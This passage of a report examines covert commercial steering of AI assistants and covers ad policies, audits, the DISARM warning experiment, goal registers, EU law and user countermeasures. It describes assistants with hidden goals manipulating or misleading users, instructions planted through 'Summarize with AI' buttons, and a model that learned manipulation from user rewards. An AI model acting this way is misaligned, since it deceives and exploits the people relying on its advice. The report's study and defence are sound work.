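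OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), updated in November, also bar political advertising and keep advertisements out of conversations that reveal grief, loneliness or serious financial hardship. If the safeguards work, they protect many of the people whom assistants exploited in the experiments by Jiang and colleagues. But Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, counted four changes to the rules between March and August, and approved companies can now advertise dietary supplements and personal loans to Americans.

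Google separates advertisements from answers less clearly. In AI Mode, its conversational search, a paid listing tagged "Sponsored" can appear among the unpaid recommendations in the middle of a generated response, according to MediaPost's *Google 'Sponsored' Ads Emerge In AI Mode* (2026). Liao and colleagues found that people were less likely to recognise advertisements in such positions. In May, Google was also testing new ad formats built with its Gemini models, as it announced in *A new generation of ads for the AI era of Search* (2026). The separate Gemini app had no advertisements in April, but an executive was open to adding them, according to Android Authority's *Gemini's clean chat interface may not stay ad-free for long* (2026).

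Qiu and Mei list the differing official positions of other companies as of May 2026. Microsoft showed paid advertisements separately from its assistant's response. Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of advertisements, advertiser influence on its responses, and product placements the user hadn't asked for. Perplexity, an AI search company, had tried advertising and pulled back, partly because of concerns about trust, according to The Keyword's *Google Outlines AI Ads Strategy as Gemini Hits 750M Users*.

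### Can outsiders check the promise?

Outsiders can check where advertisements appear much more easily than whether money affects the answers. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026), a Brookings Institution article, examines who sees advertisements on the free and low-cost plans. The three researchers had already published an audit with Ro Encarnación in August, for which they created 91 simulated accounts to represent people of different incomes and ethnic groups and used 335 prompts in more than 127,000 conversations. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports that they collected 3,602 advertisements from 191 advertisers, and that every advertisement was clearly separated from the response text.

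Lower-income accounts were more likely to receive advertisements. The odds fell by about 2% for every extra $1,000 of household income, which compounds to about 18% for an extra $10,000. The audit doesn't explain the pattern or show that OpenAI intended it.

The audit confirms the visible part of OpenAI's promise. OpenAI also promises that an advertiser's money doesn't affect what ChatGPT writes above the advertisement. Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT ads appear on 26% of commercial prompts* reports that ChatGPT also cited only 3.63% of the advertisers. This is hard to reconcile with a scheme that gives every advertiser a mention, but it doesn't rule out a smaller favour. To interpret the figure, an auditor would need to know how often ChatGPT cites similar companies that don't advertise.

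A before-and-after comparison would be a better test. An auditor could ask ChatGPT the same shopping questions before and after a company starts advertising, and track a rival that doesn't advertise over the same period. If an update to the model changes recommendations in general, the rival's results should change too. Detecting a rise from 20% to 25% in how often the company is recommended would take at least 1,100 answers in each period. A rise would need further investigation, since a company that buys advertisements may also be improving its website. Finding no rise would be good evidence that advertising had no effect of that size for that company.

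No outside test can detect every kind of influence. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* points out that users can't inspect the training data or fine-tuning, so they can't tell whether the company has subtly adjusted responses to favour a product. Running ads on a separate system from the model doesn't remove the financial incentive, since a model that encourages people to shop creates more opportunities for advertising. OpenAI says it puts user trust ahead of revenue, but the University of Sydney's *OpenAI will put ads in ChatGPT* (2026) asks whether such voluntary safeguards will survive once advertising is central to the business.

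The promise also covers only OpenAI's own advertising. A shop that builds an assistant on an OpenAI model still writes its own system prompt, and companies can still publish web pages for chatbots to repeat. *Ads for Agents* (2026) studies another route, in which advertisements reach AI agents through the servers that connect them to outside tools.

### Warning the reader during the conversation

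If steering does reach the reader, a warning might limit its effect. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings on 488 people in the United States. Participants asked a chatbot for advice on an everyday topic, such as managing their money. The chatbot, which ran on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, had a hidden harmful goal, such as nudging participants towards high-risk financial decisions.

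About half the participants used an ordinary chat window. The rest used DISARM, an interface that interrupts after the third reply to warn that the chatbot could be manipulative. DISARM then tags each manipulative reply as emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Clicking a tagged reply highlights the relevant phrase, names the tactic and explains which hidden incentive it may serve.

Participants rated how true a statement was, from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. On average, ratings moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's goal with the ordinary window and 3.3 points with DISARM, a 78% reduction. Given the margin of error, the true reduction could be anywhere from about half the shift to all of it.

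People with DISARM also trusted the chatbot's intentions less (3.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.0). DISARM had a smaller effect on whether they planned to follow its advice. Fewer than 5% of their messages challenged the chatbot's motives, and about 40% contained no resistance.

This is a much stronger result than the label and warning achieved in the sponsored-book experiment, but DISARM didn't have to detect anything. Before each reply, the chatbot wrote a plan that named any tactic and hidden incentive it would use, and the interface took its warnings from that plan. A real warning system usually wouldn't have such a plan to work from.

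Smith and colleagues also tried to identify the tactics from the text alone. Two of the researchers labelled 100 replies and reached a kappa between 0.35 and 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect. An LLM classifier's kappa with the two researchers was only 0.01 to 0.11, so the team abandoned that approach.

The experiment didn't test honest advice either, because both groups used the manipulative chatbot. The warnings may have helped people recognise bad advice, or may have made them distrust whatever the chatbot wrote. The difference matters because a real detector would sometimes flag good advice. If it wrongly flagged 10% of clean replies, and its errors were independent, a conversation with seven clean replies would have a 52% chance of at least one false warning. A student who saw a false warning beside the clean laptop reply might reject the Aldern.

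Some of the benefit may also have come from the chatbot's instructions, which told it to back off when a participant resisted. A more persistent chatbot might have regained some of its influence. The experiment concerned emotional and social pressure, so it provides little evidence about plain, factual slant like that in the shop's reply.

The 78% figure therefore shows what accurate warnings can do when the assistant is known to be manipulative. A provider could still warn users without a detector, because it can read the system prompts operators send to its models. For example, it could display a notice that the shop's assistant has instructions to promote the Corvo. The notice would give the student a reason to look for a memory figure, but it would not point out that one is missing.

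### Looking up the goal

Jiang and colleagues suggest that platforms could require operators to register their commercial goals. In the laptop example, the shop's entry might read "promote the Corvo Slim in answers about laptops", with the instruction's start and end dates. An agency that received a complaint could then check whether the assistant had a registered goal when it wrote the reply. This would work even for replies in plain, factual language. Detectors trained only on open goals did no better than guessing on those replies.

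A register shows that a goal existed, but not that it changed the answer. To show that it did, an investigator needs the system prompt and access to the same model. Suppose the investigator asks the student's question 100 times with the shop's instruction and 100 times without it. If the assistant recommends the Corvo 85 times with the instruction and 30 times without, the commercial influence is 55 percentage points by Qiu and Mei's definition.

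These two kinds of evidence can also settle the case where the shop wants to sell the Aldern but the assistant would have recommended it anyway. The register would reveal the hidden goal, and the repeated questions would show that the goal didn't change the recommendation.

Logs can supply the rest of a reply's history if they record which version of the model and system prompt produced it, which web pages the assistant read, and what was in its memory. An investigator could then trace a recommendation to an instruction that a "Summarize with AI" button had planted weeks earlier. If advertisers could bid on individual words, the logs would also have to include the word probabilities with and without the bids.

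A register would still miss some agendas. A dishonest operator may not register its goal, or may disguise it. For example, the shop could tell its assistant to "favour machines that are easy to carry", which sounds helpful to customers but also favours the Corvo. An investigator could reveal the effect by repeating questions with and without that instruction, but only if they suspected it. If the model acquired a preference in training, the register would have no entry for it, and the investigator would have no instruction to remove. Providers might also leave their own goals out of a register that they run for operators.

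Trade secrecy is the most obvious objection to disclosing system prompts. A prompt can contain months of work and unannounced promotions that competitors would like to see. A company could instead publish only the goal and let a regulator or independent auditor see the prompt in confidence.

An operator can also file a hash of each system prompt, a short string of characters that a program computes from the text. Changing even one word produces a different string, and the string doesn't reveal the text. If an agency later investigates, the operator hands over the prompt and the agency checks that it produces the same string. This prevents the operator from passing off a different prompt as the one it filed, but it doesn't prove that the assistant used the filed prompt. A provider that receives the system prompt with each request could confirm that, but no outside company could if the operator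 runs an open model on its own computers.

Privacy is a more serious objection to sharing full logs, because people tell chatbots about their health, debts and relationships. But an investigator may not need those conversations to find a hidden goal. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, reading the customer's message barely helped detectors tell whether an operator had set a goal. The investigator can instead look up the system prompt and test it with invented customers.

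Proving that an assistant exploited a particular person depends on knowing what that person disclosed. Someone who complains can provide their own conversation. Finding victims who haven't complained would require searching other people's chats, which an agency should do only with a strong reason and under strict limits.

### What the law prohibits

The European Union's AI Act prohibits some manipulation outright. Article 5, whose bans have applied since February 2025, covers AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. All of the following conditions must also hold:

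- The technique has the aim or the effect of materially distorting a person's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- It causes the person to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to, to that person or somebody else.

A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also applies only when the system materially distorts behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm.

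The words "or the effect" mean that a regulator doesn't have to prove that a company intended to distort anyone's behaviour. In its guidelines on the bans, first published in February 2025, the European Commission also broadly interprets "purposefully", a word that could otherwise imply intent. The Commission accepts that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback without its developer planning this. Carroll's model, which learned to manipulate some users because this was rewarded with a thumbs-up, shows how this could happen.

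The laptop reply would probably be lawful under Article 5. Not mentioning the laptop's memory arguably impairs the student's ability to make an informed decision, and the student buys a machine they would not otherwise have chosen. But buying a disappointing $499 laptop is unlikely to count as significant harm. Under the guidelines, harm can be financial, physical or psychological, and whether it is significant depends on its severity, scale and duration, and on how vulnerable the person is. An airline that uses customers' poverty to sell them vouchers worth $270 less than their refunds might meet the standard, especially if it does so to thousands of people. A mental-health app that secretly promotes drugs is a clearer case.

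Under the Act's preamble, common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, are not manipulative in themselves. The guidelines likewise distinguish manipulation from transparent persuasion. A labelled advertisement below an answer is therefore unlikely to break the ban, but a hidden one may break consumer law, so this exception protects it less.

Srivastav and colleagues argue that bans like this will be hard to enforce because detectors are weak. That is a strong objection if regulators have only the text, but national authorities can also demand documents from companies. A system prompt that tells an assistant to exploit anxious customers would be much better evidence than a detector's score. Knowing which companies to investigate is the harder problem. Fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, have been available only since August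 2025, so there is little enforcement practice to show how authorities will apply the conditions.

An older European rule may be more useful against everyday steering. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive requires companies to disclose clearly when someone has paid for a product to rank higher in search results. A regulator only has to show that there was an undisclosed payment, not that anyone suffered significant harm. The rule could plausibly apply to a shopping assistant that searches for products, but it would be harder to apply to a shop that favours its own stock, since nobody has paid for the ranking.

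The United States has no equivalent of Article 5. Its ban on deceptive commercial practices, as the Federal Trade Commission interpreted it in a 2015 policy, could cover disguised advertisements in chatbots, though Erickson considers it unclear how such laws apply to conversational search. Recent federal action has mostly consisted of inquiries, which can reveal facts but don't create new rules. In September 2025 the Commission ordered seven companies with companion chatbots, including OpenAI, Meta and Google's parent company, to explain, among other things, how they make money from users' engagement. In January 2026 Senator Ed Markey wrote to OpenAI and other AI companies about advertising in their chatbots.

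### What readers can do for themselves

Some tools work without the provider's or operator's help. The simplest is an ad blocker, which should be able to hide a labelled advertisement below an answer relatively easily because the page marks where it is. ChatGPT users can also remove these advertisements by paying for a higher plan or accepting lower limits on the free one. But readers need the least help with labelled advertisements. *Ads in AI Report 2026* (2026), from Adblock Plus, a company with an obvious interest in the subject, calls the way assistants choose advertisements a "black box" for users. Hiding the advertisement doesn't reveal how the assistant chose the rest of the answer.

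A blocker that removes advertising from within an answer needs a detector, such as the token classifier from *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*. Deleting or rewriting the passages that the detector marks would not restore the missing memory figure. To restore it, the blocker would have to look up both machines and work out which facts matter over four years, which would be giving new advice rather than blocking an advertisement.

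Users can also ask the assistant whether it has an agenda. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) suggests letting people control advertising through the conversation, since many already try to do so. This could work well with an honest provider, but a steered assistant may say it has no agenda.

Asking for a different format may work better than asking about motives. Maier and colleagues found that a prompt of about 30 tokens asking for a table defeated the sponsored recommendations in all 12 models they tested. A table makes it harder to describe one product warmly and another briefly, and an empty cell is easier to notice than a missing sentence. A table helps most when the user knows which columns to request. Anyone booking a flight will think of price, but the student may not think to ask for memory, and an assistant that chooses the columns can leave it out.

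A second assistant from a different company can help with this kind of omission. The student could ask it the original question without showing it the shop's reply, so that the reply doesn't influence its answer. Suppose, as before, that a steered assistant omits the memory in 80% of its replies and an honest one in 40%. With only the shop's assistant, the student learns about the memory 20% of the time. If the second assistant is honest and its omissions are independent of the first one's, both omit the memory 0.8 × 0.4 = 32% of the time, so the student learns about it 68% of the time. A third assistant, also honest and independent, would raise this to about 87%.

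Real assistants are less independent than this. They learn from much of the same text and may search the same web, so a company that publishes enough promotional posts online can influence several of them at once. The second assistant may also have its own agenda. An assistant trained to treat competing options consistently would be a better choice, but users can't easily tell which ones were trained that way.

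Disagreement between assistants gives the student something to ask about, though it doesn't prove that either is steered, because honest advisers also differ. If one assistant recommends the Corvo for its weight and another recommends the Aldern for its memory, the student can check both specifications on the manufacturers' websites and decide without finding out which assistant, if either, was steered.
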